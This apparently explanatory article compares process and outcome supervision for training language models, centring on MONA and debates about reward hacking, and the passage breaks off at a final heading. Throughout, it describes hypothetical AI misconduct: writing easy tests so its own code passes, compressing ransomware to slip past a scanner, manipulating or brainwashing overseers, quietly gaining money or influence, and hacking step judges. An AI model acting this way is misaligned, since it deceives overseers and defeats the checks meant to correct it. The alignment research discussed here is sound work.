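# Is step-by-step approval just outcome supervision over a shorter horizon?

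## What it means to reward steps instead of outcomes

Process supervision trains AI systems, mostly language models, by rewarding each step of their work. Outcome supervision bases the reward on the final result, such as whether the answer to a math problem matches the answer key or whether a program passes its tests. A step is any unit of the model's behavior that gets its own score, such as a line of reasoning, a turn of dialogue or an action like editing a file. Some researchers favor process supervision because it may produce more accurate models. Others favor it for safety, because rewarding results rewards any method that produces them, including cheating, while a person judging steps can withhold the reward from methods that make no sense to them. Critics reply that a step's score is just another result, and that a model can learn to maximize it like any other.

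### Policy, reward and return

Both kinds of supervision are usually used in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. OpenAI's tutorial *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* defines the main terms. A policy is the rule the system uses to pick its next action from what it has observed. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, and the observation is the text so far. A reward is a number that measures how well the system is doing. An episode is one complete run, from the opening prompt to the last action. The return from a step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. Training adjusts the policy to make actions with a high return more likely.

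The sum often gives later rewards less weight. A discount factor, written γ (gamma), multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that the return from step t is

rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

The optimization horizon is the number of later steps whose rewards count when training reinforces a step. When the discount factor γ is 1, every later reward counts in full. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also allows γ = 0, in which case only the current step's reward counts. This is one-step training, called myopic training in much of the literature.

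A small problem shows how the rewards differ. A teacher buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils at 50 cents a pencil and pays with a 20-dollar bill. How much change should the teacher get? The three solutions below have four steps each. A step scores 1 if it and all the steps before it are right, and 0 otherwise.

| Step | Correct solution | Canceling errors | Late slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 12 = 36 pencils (1) | 3 × 12 = 36 pencils (1) | 3 × 12 = 36 pencils (1) |
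| 2 | 36 × 0.50 = 18 dollars (1) | 36 × 0.50 = 16 dollars (0) | 36 × 0.50 = 18 dollars (1) |
| 3 | 20 − 18 = 2 dollars (1) | 20 − 16 = 2 dollars (0) | 20 − 18 = 3 dollars (0) |
| 4 | Answer: 2 dollars (1) | Answer: 2 dollars (0) | Answer: 3 dollars (0) |
| Reward for the outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Outcome supervision uses only the bottom row. The solution with canceling errors gets the same reward as the correct one, so training makes its two false sums more likely along with its one true sum. The solution with the late slip gets no reward, although its first two steps were fine. Step scoring reverses the order of these two faulty solutions, with two points for the one with the late slip and one point for the one with canceling errors.

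The horizon is a separate choice from whether to score steps or outcomes. For the late slip, the return from step 1 is 2 when the discount factor γ is 1, 1.5 when γ = 0.5, and 1 when γ = 0. A developer can therefore score every step and still reinforce the first step for points given for a later one. One-step training on outcomes alone hardly works, because with a single reward at the end and γ = 0, the first three steps get no training signal.

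### Process reward models

People cannot mark every step of the millions of solutions that a training run may produce, so developers train a second model to do the marking. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model (ORM) takes a question q and a full solution x, and outputs the probability p = ORM(q, x) that the final answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) takes the question, the steps so far and the new step, and outputs a prediction pₜ = PRM([q, x₁…xₜ₋₁], xₜ) of whether the new step is correct. The labels for training a PRM come mostly from human annotators or, as *LeanPRM* (2026) notes, from the outcomes of sampled continuations. In the sampling method, a model finishes the solution from a given step many times, and software counts how often the final answer is correct.

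Approval is the score an overseer gives a step based on how good the step seems. The overseer may be a human or a model, such as a PRM.

A "correct" step is harder to define than the pencil problem suggests. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo before reaching the right answer. Every step before it counted as "correct", and that step and all later ones counted as "incorrect", which is the rule in the table above. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had annotators label steps as positive, neutral or negative, and a positive step had to be right and also make progress toward the solution. Even human step labels therefore carry some information about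 results, because annotators in both projects judged steps partly by where they were leading and could see the right answer while they worked. The earlier project showed them a full reference solution, and the later one showed them the final answer.

### Reward hacking, in one step or several

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way that the system's designer would not want if the designer understood it. The paper proposes Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which is one-step training on an overseer's forward-looking approval. The case for this method depends on dividing reward hacking into two kinds.

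In single-step reward hacking, the policy takes one undesired action and receives a high reward for it. One example is sycophancy, where a chatbot gives the answer that matches the user's beliefs and the user rates it highly.

In multi-step reward hacking, a model earns a high return through an undesired strategy that runs over several steps. The return depends on at least two of those steps together, and none of them would have secured it alone. In one of the paper's test environments, for instance, a model writes the tests for a program and then writes the program. It can learn to write tests so easy that almost any code will pass. The canceling errors in the pencil problem have the same structure, since either false sum alone would have led to a wrong answer.

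Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be much harder to catch, because an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one and reinforcement learning can find strategies that no human understands. They cite the Go program AlphaGo, which beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who only later saw how good it was. Winning at Go is exactly defined, so a strategy that scores well is good even if it baffles people. When the reward only approximates what people want, a baffling strategy that scores well might be brilliant or might exploit flaws in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which.

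The division depends on what counts as one step. In the paper, a step ends when the policy receives a reward or when the environment responds in a way the policy can take into account. A step could be one line of algebra or a whole program. If designers score a whole program at once, any trick inside it becomes a single-step hack, and a very long step is also hard to judge.

### From approval-directed agents to mathematics

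The safety argument predates the experiments. In December 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an "approval-directed" agent. It estimates how a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In chess, it would play the moves that look best to its overseer, even when better ones exist. Christiano thought this limitation might be acceptable because the overseer has to judge only the next action, which is far easier than judging the entire future that a goal might bring about. A careless overseer would also probably end up with a careless agent rather than one that pursues the wrong goal with all its ability. But he also saw that an overseer may rate an action highly because they don't understand it, and that an agent built to maximize ratings might find exactly those actions.

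The post *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) explains that an agent that maximizes the evaluation a human will eventually give has a reason to deceive or brainwash that human. If the human's present self evaluates the plan instead, "brainwash the human" gets a low score and the agent drops it. The post also notes that no person could inspect the billions of plans a capable system would consider, so a learned substitute has to do it, and nobody knows what happens when its evaluations differ from the person's. A PRM is one such substitute.

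Ought (2022), the organization that was building the research assistant Elicit, turned the intuition into a program in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. It argued for judging steps because many important tasks, such as forecasting over decades, yield outcome data too late or never, and because a system can't game an outcome measure that training doesn't use. In one example, an AI advises a business. An outcome-based adviser learns from returns on past decisions and so favors actions that look good in hindsight, while a process-based one imitates actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor who has tools for a thorough evaluation. Ought credited the ideas mainly to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. Beyond scoring steps, it called for systems made of parts that each have a role people can understand. It also conceded that training a whole system end to end on a single metric will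 almost always improve that metric, so anyone who avoids such training is under constant pressure to use it. According to a note added in January 2025 to *Thoughts on process based supervision*, an essay on the proposal, people now also call the idea MONA.

Uesato and others at DeepMind then ran the first broad comparison, on grade-school word problems. Models that learned from final answers alone got 23.5% of the problems wrong, close to the 22.3% for models that imitated human-written solutions. The gap in reasoning was larger. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's. In one of those flawed solutions, the model wrote that a character "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the right total.

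These reasoning error rates are noisy because the two raters of a solution often disagreed. Imitation also differs from rewarding steps, which Uesato and colleagues tested too. They treated each step as its own episode, sampled 96 candidates for it, kept the one that the PRM scored highest, and trained the model on the resulting solutions. This reduced the reasoning error rate to 3.8%. Training against an outcome reward model did just as well, at 3.4%. They attribute this to the outcome reward model having in effect learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer. In other domains, bad conduct can improve the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported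 satisfaction.

The following year, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two kinds of reward model on MATH, a harder set of problems, using about 800,000 human step labels. Each reward model had to pick the best of many sampled solutions. The PRM's picks were correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems, well above the outcome reward model's rate. On new exam questions in mathematics and science, the PRM scored 72.9% and the outcome reward model 63.8%. The two large models were trained on different data, but the PRM also did better in a smaller comparison that varied only the kind of label.

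OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the public announcement of this work, described training a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". In the experiment, however, the model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed, so no step reward ever changed its behavior. The paper argues, citing Ought, that process supervision is "inherently safer", but the experiment measured only how often the final answers were right.

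Neither project tested whether a model would learn to exploit mistakes in the step scores under longer training. PRMs do make mistakes, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that using such a learned judge lets models game the step scores, a problem that automatic answer-checking had removed for outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues similarly acknowledge that any kind of approval is mathematically a reward, and that a model trained on it still has an incentive to manipulate its source, for example by persuading a human rater that an action will turn out well. If training rewards a step's approval, that approval may itself be an outcome.

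## The argument that approving a step is rewarding a short-term outcome

People who say that step approval is just a quicker outcome may mean any of three things. The first is that approval is an event the model causes, and therefore an outcome like any other. The second is that training on approval and training on reward are interchangeable, because a formula converts one into the other. The third is that a model can manipulate its overseer a little at each step, until a series of approved steps leads to a result the overseer never wanted.

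Both sides accept that approval is an outcome, but this settles little of the dispute. Step-by-step approval and outcome supervision are interchangeable in theory, but only if the scores are exact and the model can't influence the training setup. Manipulation is still a worry, but only when the overseer foresees a good result without seeing how the model will bring it about.

### Approval as an event the model causes

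Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who wrote the essay on process-based supervision mentioned earlier, at first shared this criticism. He imagines asking an AI to design cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distance. The AI thinks for a while and prints a first step, then thinks again and prints the next. The printouts look like an orderly process, but each is the result of thinking that nobody can inspect, and the training rewards the printout. Byrnes thought it was "almost a shell game" to call this "process-based".

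Byrnes changed his view of the proposal after a long exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who had explained it to him. In Byrnes's account, Karnofsky's version doesn't require anyone to understand the AI's thinking, and the AI may brainstorm for five hours without anyone reading a word of it. The safety comes from isolating the AI while it thinks and from limiting which of its actions each score can reinforce. While it thinks, the AI has no live internet access and no contact with people. When it proposes something that would affect the outside world, such as sending an email, the developers sometimes pause the run and have an auditor judge the proposal before anyone carries it out. Training uses the auditor's score to reinforce or discourage only what the AI did since its previous proposal. It therefore never passes credit back through a period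 in which the AI's actions had consequences in the world.

Suppose an AI gains a little money or influence that it shouldn't have without anyone noticing, and this helps with its task. Outcome supervision would reinforce the behavior, and over many rounds the AI could grow bolder and better at hiding it. Karnofsky's scheme doesn't reward the gain, because the auditor gives the score before the gain exists. Byrnes agrees that the scheme solves the problem it is meant to solve. It isn't meant to stop an AI that behaves well throughout training and then turns on its overseers.

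To show how odd the resulting incentive is, Byrnes also describes an employee who believes, with every email, that the world will end just before they press Send. The employee expects their boss to decide afterwards, at the gates of heaven, whether sending it would have been right. Even a lazy or selfish employee normally cares a little about the reply, but this one cares only whether the boss expects a good reply.

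So approval is an outcome, but the model can influence it only through what the overseer sees when judging. The model can raise its score with a persuasive description of the email, but not through the email's effect on its recipient. The critic has shown that the model has a reason to please the overseer, which the MONA researchers accept. The critic would need a further argument to show that the model has a reason to change anything else in the world.

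### Converting approval into reward

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, supplied a more formal argument in 2020. Let M(s,a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s. One-step training teaches the model to choose the action with the highest M. Ngo asked which reward would make ordinary long-horizon training teach the same choices, and the answer is

R(s,a) = M(s,a) − γ · max M(s′,a′)

Here s′ is the situation that action a leads to, and "max" means the highest approval available for any next action a′. The reward is the approval of the current action minus the discounted value of that highest approval.

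The formula rearranges a standard definition. In reinforcement learning, the optimal value function, Q*, gives the return from taking an action and then acting as well as possible. This return equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Ngo replaced Q* with M and solved for the reward.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 1, the model must choose between two actions, and the episode ends after one more step. The reward for that last step is just its approval.

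| Action | Approval now | Best approval at the next step | Converted reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| b | 3 | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

Action b now has the larger immediate reward. Long-horizon training still favors a because it also counts the 4 points that follow a. The returns equal the original approvals, 5 for a and 3 for b, so both kinds of training teach the model to choose a.

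The conversion also works in reverse. If each action's approval is its Q* value, calculated from the true reward, one-step training on approval has the same optimal policy as ordinary training on the true reward. Daniel Filan, who interviewed MONA co-author David Lindner on the podcast AXRP, pointed out that MONA with this kind of approval would be ordinary reinforcement learning.

The mathematics is correct, but the two kinds of training it compares use different numbers. If developers keep the same approvals and lengthen the horizon, action a totals 5 + 4 = 9 and action b totals 3 + 1 = 4. Suppose b instead led to a situation where the best approval was 7. Then b would total 3 + 7 = 10, and long-horizon training would favor it even though the overseer preferred a. The subtraction in Ngo's formula prevents this. Adding up step scores without it rewards the model for reaching situations where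 the overseer gives high scores, which one-step training on the same scores doesn't do.

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the conversion proves too much. Suppose every action is given a fixed random score and the model chooses the action with the highest score. The formula turns those scores into a reward too, yet nobody would expect the resulting behavior to include seeking power. Every policy is optimal for some reward, so finding a matching reward doesn't show whether a policy is dangerous. Turner concluded that an argument about approval has to examine how the overseer decides what to approve. The converted reward is also a poor example of outcome supervision because it rewards particular actions and generally can't be rewritten to reward results alone.

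Ngo noted another condition: the model can't influence the training setup. If a model can raise its own score at certain moments, long-horizon training gives it a reason to steer toward them, while one-step training mostly doesn't. He thought this difference would rarely matter, because a model is unlikely to stumble on a way to rewrite its training code, and one that does so on purpose already has the wrong aims. That seems right for rewriting code, but it is less convincing for a model that produces part of its own evaluation, like the one in the previous section that writes the tests for its own program. Such a model can tamper with its evaluation just by doing the task badly.

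### Small errors in approval and in reward

Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of the MONA paper, accepted the conversion but still defended one-step training. He agreed that if people could give perfect approval, they could also give perfect reward. But in practice people make mistakes, and he argued that a small error in a reward can give a model an incentive to do something catastrophic, whereas a small error in approval is unlikely to.

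His reason was that almost any simple long-term goal makes it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off, whereas approval encourages those things only if the overseer approves of them. He gave the example of a boat-racing game in which an AI learned to drive in circles because this scored well. A person judging each move wouldn't have approved of the circling. Shah conceded that a person assigning rewards by hand might also have stopped it, but he took this as a sign that people are better at judging actions than at designing rewards. He also saw little point in the conversion, because approval already shows the model which action was good, and after the conversion the model has to work that out again from delayed rewards.

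Ngo replied that competent approval must contain the same errors. An agent rewarded for collecting berries has a reason to gather resources and power. If an overseer instead approves of whatever actions seem likely to lead to more berries, and predicts well, the agent has the same reason. Shah answered that an overseer would disapprove if they saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries. Ngo responded that an equally watchful overseer who assigned rewards could penalize this too.

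Ngo also thought that approval would be far harder to provide than a reward for outcomes. The developers of AlphaGo needed only a rule that recognized a win. He estimated that the project would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the merits of each move before they could train the program to play it. Shah pointed out that when results take a century to arrive, somebody has to predict them either way. He preferred that people do it, perhaps with AI help, because nobody can yet trust a model to select actions by human standards.

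Shah eventually concluded that he and Ngo disagreed mainly about how people judge actions. Ngo believed that people mostly estimate consequences, in which case they might as well wait and look at the real ones. Shah believed that people rely more on habits and rules of thumb. Most people reject killing one person to provide organs for five others, and he doubted that they reach that judgment by adding up outcomes. But he agreed that an overseer less capable than the model would probably have to judge by consequences. He expected to avoid this by strengthening the overseer, for example through debate, where two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. His defense of approval therefore depends on a method for keeping the overseer more capable than the model, and Ngo's argument is stronger without one.

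Turner offered a different reason for optimism. He compared rewarding an agent when he has a fun day, with "fun day" defined slightly wrong, to approving each action based on whether it seems likely to lead to a fun adventure. A powerful agent might maximize the flawed reward by seizing control of everything that affects the measurement. Under approval, each step of a plan to gain power would need separate approval, and many such approvals would have to combine to produce a dangerous policy. He thought this was possible but wasn't convinced it would happen.

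Ngo denied that the judgments were separate, because the overseer asks the same question each time with the same blind spots and will tend to make the same mistake. Turner later said that he had been thinking about how a model reasons, while Ngo was talking about how people train it, and the exchange stopped there. Another participant distinguished independent errors scattered across many judgments, which do limited harm, from a wrong belief about what people want, which can do as much damage as a bad reward if it feeds into many judgments. Shah's claim about small errors is plausible for independent errors but much weaker for shared ones, and human biases are usually shared across judgments.

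### Approving steps after seeing what happened

Suppose the model sends an email and nobody can tell yet whether it was a good one. With long-horizon training, a developer can give no reward at first and a high or low reward once the reply arrives, and the training passes the credit back to the email. With one-step training, the overseer has to decide immediately. Shah suggested that the overseer could instead wait until the whole episode has run, look at it, and then score each action separately.

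Ngo called this "semi-myopia". The training rule still has a one-step horizon, since each action is reinforced only by its own score, but the scores now reflect what happened later. He considered it a useful compromise that makes the overseer's job easier, but showed that it makes multi-step manipulation possible again. Suppose the model's first ten actions mislead the overseer into thinking that the eleventh situation is wonderful. The overseer approves of all ten in hindsight, and training reinforces the whole scheme as it would if a large reward had arrived at the end, except that the overseer has assigned the credit to the earlier actions.

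A discount factor of zero is therefore not enough to keep later results out of the training signal. So Farquhar and colleagues require that approval not depend on an action's observed consequences, which rules out several popular ways of generating step scores automatically. Shah has said he would probably relax this requirement for an AI using a computer by letting the overseer see the screen immediately after each action, because that seems safe and would catch silly mistakes.

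### Manipulating the overseer one step at a time

Ngo argues that step-by-step approval can reward manipulation even if the overseer doesn't wait for results. He imagines a model that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, where each paragraph earns only its own score. The novel it plans happens to contain persuasive propaganda in favor of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict how the rest of the book will go, and a sufficiently detailed prediction contains the propaganda. The overseer reads it, finds it persuasive, and gives the first paragraph a slightly higher score. Training has then rewarded the model for planning to manipulate its overseer.

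Ngo answers the objection that nobody predicts a book in that much detail by arguing that an overseer who can't predict details can't reward plans that depend on them. A model building a rocket gets credit for making the right nuts and bolts only if the overseer can tell months ahead which ones the rocket will need. He thinks that engineering depends on exact details more than persuasion does, so an overseer who can predict well enough to reward rocket building could probably predict well enough to reward propaganda. The argument is explicitly about models that can compete with those trained on outcomes, and it doesn't rule out a less capable model whose overseer predicts only roughly. Ngo also accepted one exception, raised by the researcher Evan Hubinger. A model that learns to copy what its overseer would have done is scored on how closely it matches, so nobody evaluates the consequences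 of its actions. But Ngo doubted that copying would keep up with other methods.

Filan put the novel example to Lindner. Lindner accepted that a manipulative policy could be optimal under one-step training, but argued that training was unlikely to find it. Training changes a model a little at a time, and each change has to get more immediate approval than the alternatives. The early steps of a multi-step hack usually look strange or pointless to the overseer, so the overseer has no reason to score them highly. Lindner thought Ngo's example starts with a model that already plans far ahead and has the goal of deceiving people.

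Filan then invented a case that doesn't require such a model. An AI that makes chemicals produces, by accident, one that is slightly toxic and makes people feel good. The overseer imagines a woozy future self giving a thumbs-up after using it, takes this as a good sign, and gives a thumbs-up now. A slightly stronger version earns slightly more approval, so training can move toward stronger versions in small steps. Filan called the story unrealistic. Lindner thought the problem was that the future reward had influenced the present approval.

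The two of them then worked out when this can happen. An overseer who doesn't foresee the hack's payoff won't reward the preparations for it, and one who foresees the payoff and understands how it comes about will disapprove. The problem arises when the overseer can tell that a plan will produce a good-looking result but can't tell that it does so by bad means. Lindner thought this was uncommon, but he agreed that it could happen with a prediction market, because some traders may bet on a high final score without caring how it comes about.

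Filan added the case of an AI that proposes delegating a task to another program or to a company. The overseer can check the instructions and reasonably expect the task to get done, but doesn't know what methods the program or company will use. Lindner said that avoiding such cases was the key problem in choosing an approval signal, and that he had no general solution.

The combination seems more common than Lindner suggested, because it occurs in ordinary delegation. For example, a manager may approve a sales plan because the forecast is good, without asking how the team will meet it. So a model can have a reason to manipulate its overseer over several steps even when each step earns only its own score. The risk grows as the overseer relies more on predicted results and less on understanding how they will be achieved.

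### One-step training and short-sighted thinking

Ngo and Shah agreed that one-step training, which never rewards a model for later results, need not stop the model from thinking about them. If an overseer approves of actions that will turn out well in the long run, the best way to get approval is to work out which actions those are. Planning is as useful to a model trained on the optimal value function as to one trained on the reward itself. Hubinger cared much more about producing short-sighted thinking than about the training procedure, because he hoped such thinking would prevent models from deceiving their developers. He found it plausible that long-horizon training could produce it too.

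Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two sources of foresight. It can come from optimization, when training passes later rewards back to earlier actions, or from the approval itself, when an overseer scores an action highly because it seems useful for the future. MONA removes the first source and deliberately keeps the second, so the model learns only long-term strategies that make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues also prove, under assumptions that the next section examines, that the model has no incentive to control the situations and rewards that come after its current step.

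A model rewarded only for approval of each step may still develop longer-term goals. Byrnes points out that a model that thinks for a long time within one step benefits from setting subgoals, planning ahead and predicting how the auditor will react. It also needs expectations about the future, because the auditor's own expectations affect the score. Byrnes thinks the model will probably come to want some of the future results it anticipates for their own sake. Training strengthens that desire as long as it fits with getting approval, and weakens it if it ever lowers the model's approval on the next step. The conflict might first appear in a situation unlike anything in training, when it could be too late to correct the model.

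The MONA paper accepts a version of this. A model might use a single approved action to commit its later self to a course that serves its own goals. Training would not reward it for doing so, but a model capable of doing well in training might also be the kind that thinks of this.

### Whether single-step hacks are the lesser problem

If one-step training leaves single-step hacks in place, its value depends on whether those hacks are more tolerable than multi-step ones. Farquhar and colleagues say their approach assumes that single actions are easier to evaluate than long sequences and that single-step hacks typically do less harm.

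The first assumption underlies their view that multi-step hacks are harder to catch. Lindner told Filan that ten steps allow far more tricks than one, whatever the size of a step. He also finds it much easier to judge a research proposal than to come up with one, so he expects that a model trained on his approval could become a better researcher than he is.

Byrnes is doubtful, because a single step may make sense only to someone who knows the whole project. Imagine that an AI is designing an airplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier about the temperature used to temper its steel. This may be the right question, but to know that, the auditor needs to understand the design so far and a good deal of metallurgy. The auditor must also be able to tell the one useful question from thousands of similar ones, because the model is optimizing for the highest score, not for a good airplane. In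 the worst case, the auditor would have to redo most of the project.

Byrnes sees a similar difficulty when the AI proposes to buy a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor can't easily check whether the AI really is unsure. A request that only looks as if it would clear up the AI's confusion may score as well as one that would.

AlphaGo's 37th move is the usual example of a good step that an overseer would reject, but Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks it is a poor example. Lee Sedol thought hard about the move, and the commentators found it unusual but largely understandable. Some AI openings look wrong for longer, but they often make sense once a person looks about ten moves ahead in a game of around 200. Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgments of a good amateur to see how far it can surpass its overseer. Until someone runs a test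 like that, there are mostly only opinions on how much judging single steps would hurt performance on long projects.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised the most direct challenge in *All of Daniel Kokotajlo's Comments + Replies*, a public log of his forum comments. He pictured an AI that learns to use a computer through a trillion small actions. For each action, one model generates arguments in favor, another generates arguments against, and a third model's verdict becomes the reward. He asked whether this wouldn't "basically hack the judges" and so produce actions that look good to them but accomplish nothing.

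Shah replied that a system this weak was unlikely to hack anyone, and that ordinary mistakes by the overseer would do little damage. If the AI is booking a table at a restaurant and the overseer carelessly approves a click on the "Menu" link, the overseer can see the history and will next approve going back, then clicking "Book", so the assistant is only slightly inefficient. He also recommended larger steps, of perhaps a hundred clicks each, if the actions Kokotajlo had in mind were single clicks.

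This is a good answer for weak systems, because errors do little harm when the next step can undo them. It doesn't cover a capable model that searches for whatever the judges overrate, since it would exploit the same weakness repeatedly. Another commenter gave a better argument for that case, which is that judges may well be open to hacking, but a person's approval of the end result of a weeks-long task is surely easier to hack than their approval of one step. This supports the MONA researchers' first assumption as a comparison between the two kinds of approval, but it doesn't show that anyone can judge the steps of a very capable model well enough.

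The assumption about harm has broader support. The MONA researchers argue that developers can make each step small enough to limit its effect on the world. They also expect most single-step hacks to be useless rather than dangerous, because an AI has reason to acquire power and resources only when it is rewarded for distant results. Byrnes, who is skeptical of much else in MONA, mostly agrees. He expects the training to gradually turn the AI's explanations into manipulation, and even disinformation where the auditor can't check. But the AI would be manipulating the auditor to get a high score for its current proposal, which he considers much less bad than persuading people to help an AI escape.

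Step size is the weak point. One command on the right server can do lasting damage, and a step that contains hours of work allows the long deceptions that short steps are supposed to prevent. Very small steps are safer, but the overseer may learn almost nothing from them about whether the work is going well. Lindner advises using the longest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't recover from. Developers would have to estimate that length for each model, which he expects to take careful reasoning about possible harms and tests of how well the overseers judge steps of different lengths.

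## What a shorter horizon changes in theory

As the pencil problem showed, how often a model gets a score and how far training carries each score back to earlier steps are separate choices, although the term "process supervision" blurs them. They combine in four ways:

| | Training carries later scores back to earlier steps | Each score reinforces only its own step |
|---|---|---|
| One score at the end | Ordinary outcome supervision | Only the last step gets a training signal |
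| A score for every step | Step rewards with a long horizon | One-step training, including MONA |

Scoring a model more often doesn't by itself shorten the horizon. A model trained to maximize its total score will take a step that scores poorly if that raises later scores by more. Farquhar and colleagues argue that step scores used this way can even make bad behavior harder to detect, because they reward a process that looks good and leads to a high final score.

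They imagine an agent that earns money by using a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware. Its developers scan all outgoing code and penalize anything malicious. If training rewards earlier steps for later profit, the agent can learn to compress the code first so that the scanner misses it. Under one-step training, the compression would have to earn approval by itself, and an overseer has no reason to prefer compressed code.

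### Three training objectives

The MONA paper writes each kind of training as a rule for which action a the trained policy takes in a situation sᵢ. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action that maximizes

r(sᵢ, a) + the expected value of [γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

where the later actions come from the same policy. One-step training drops everything after the first term and maximizes only

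r(sᵢ, a)

MONA also looks at a single step, but adds a second kind of reward:

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward from the task, and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. Without rᴬ, one-step training would not reinforce preparatory work, such as reading a file before editing it, unless the task immediately rewarded that work. In practice one score can combine both parts, and the paper's experiments with language models don't separate them.

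### What the model has an incentive to control

Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper compares which things a model could benefit from controlling under MONA and under ordinary training. It relies on a method from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), in which an analyst draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and marks the model's decision and rewards. The model has an "instrumental control incentive" over something if it could get more reward by using its decision to control that thing.

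One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. Because arrows lead from the posts through the opinions to the clicks, the system may have an incentive to change the user's opinions, for example with polarizing posts that make the user's clicks more predictable. In general, a diagram allows a control incentive over X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a reward.

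In ordinary reinforcement learning, the current action affects the next situation, which affects the one after it, and each situation affects a reward that counts. The model may therefore have an incentive to control every situation and reward from now to the end of the episode. Under MONA, the only rewards that count for the current action are its immediate reward and its approval. The model can have an incentive to control those two and the situation the action directly produces, but no later situation or reward.

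The theorem's result for MONA is stronger than its result for ordinary training. A diagram "allows" an incentive if the incentive exists in at least one world that fits the arrows, so ordinary training need not create a useful opportunity for manipulation in every task. MONA's diagram has no chain of arrows that would allow the incentive, so the incentive cannot exist in any world that fits the arrows.

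The proof only traces arrows in a diagram, so the result depends on the diagram being accurate. The diagram for MONA has no arrow from later situations to the current approval. Under Ngo's "semi-myopia", the overseer scores in hindsight, which adds that arrow, so the theorem no longer applies.

The theorem also covers only incentives, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes from intentions. A control incentive exists if the best policies would benefit from influencing something, whereas an intention is the reason an agent chose its policy. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the longer-term goals that Byrnes expects a model to develop.

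The model also still has an incentive to manipulate the current approval. Farquhar and colleagues would let a model explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer scores it. They acknowledge that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

### A two-step example

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer scores the tests on how useful they seem, and the program's score is the share of those tests that it passes. The overseer would give easy tests 0.8, and the program would pass all of them, scoring 1.0. The overseer would give thorough tests 0.9, but the program would pass only 60% of them, scoring 0.6. The developers want thorough tests.

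| What reinforces the choice of tests | Easy tests | Thorough tests | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores, added up | 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | Easy |
| The overseer's score only | 0.8 | 0.9 | Thorough |
| Approval computed from the later score | 1.0 | 0.6 | Easy |
| The overseer's score, with easy tests misjudged | 0.95 | 0.9 | Easy |

Adding up the scores favors easy tests, although the overseer correctly prefers thorough ones. Moderate discounting doesn't change this, because easy tests score 0.1 lower now but 0.4 higher later, so their total is higher whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.25.

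One-step training reduces how much the overseer has to know. To stop the trick under ordinary training, the overseer would have to score easy tests below 0.5, which requires recognizing that they inflate the later score and roughly by how much. Under one-step training, the overseer only has to rate thorough tests higher than easy ones, which it can do without suspecting the trick.

This advantage disappears if the approval comes from the later score, because that score made easy tests attractive. If developers add it to the overseer's original score, the totals are again 1.8 and 1.5, as in ordinary training.

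The mistake in the last row of the table doesn't depend on any link between the steps. The overseer overrates easy tests, and one-step training passes on the mistake. Thorough tests lead by only 0.1, so any larger error in favor of easy tests reverses the choice. Such an error would also do harm under ordinary training, but one-step training cannot use results to correct it.

One-step training need not make a model less capable. The MONA paper proves a version of Filan's point that, with ideal approval, one-step training finds the same best policy as ordinary training. A second theorem shows that if approval equals the reward an expert would go on to collect, the trained policy earns at least as much as the expert. Perfect imitation would only match the expert, so Farquhar and colleagues cite this result as a reason to think MONA could produce systems with superhuman abilities.

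However, both theorems define success by the reward the developers wrote down. In the example, the "ideal" approval would credit easy tests with the later reward of 1.0 and thorough ones with 0.6, so the model would choose easy tests. Approval based on an honest expert's expected score has the same flaw, because honest programs pass easy tests too. MONA's protection therefore depends on an overseer who judges whether the tests are useful rather than accurately predicting the score.

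### Horizons of several steps

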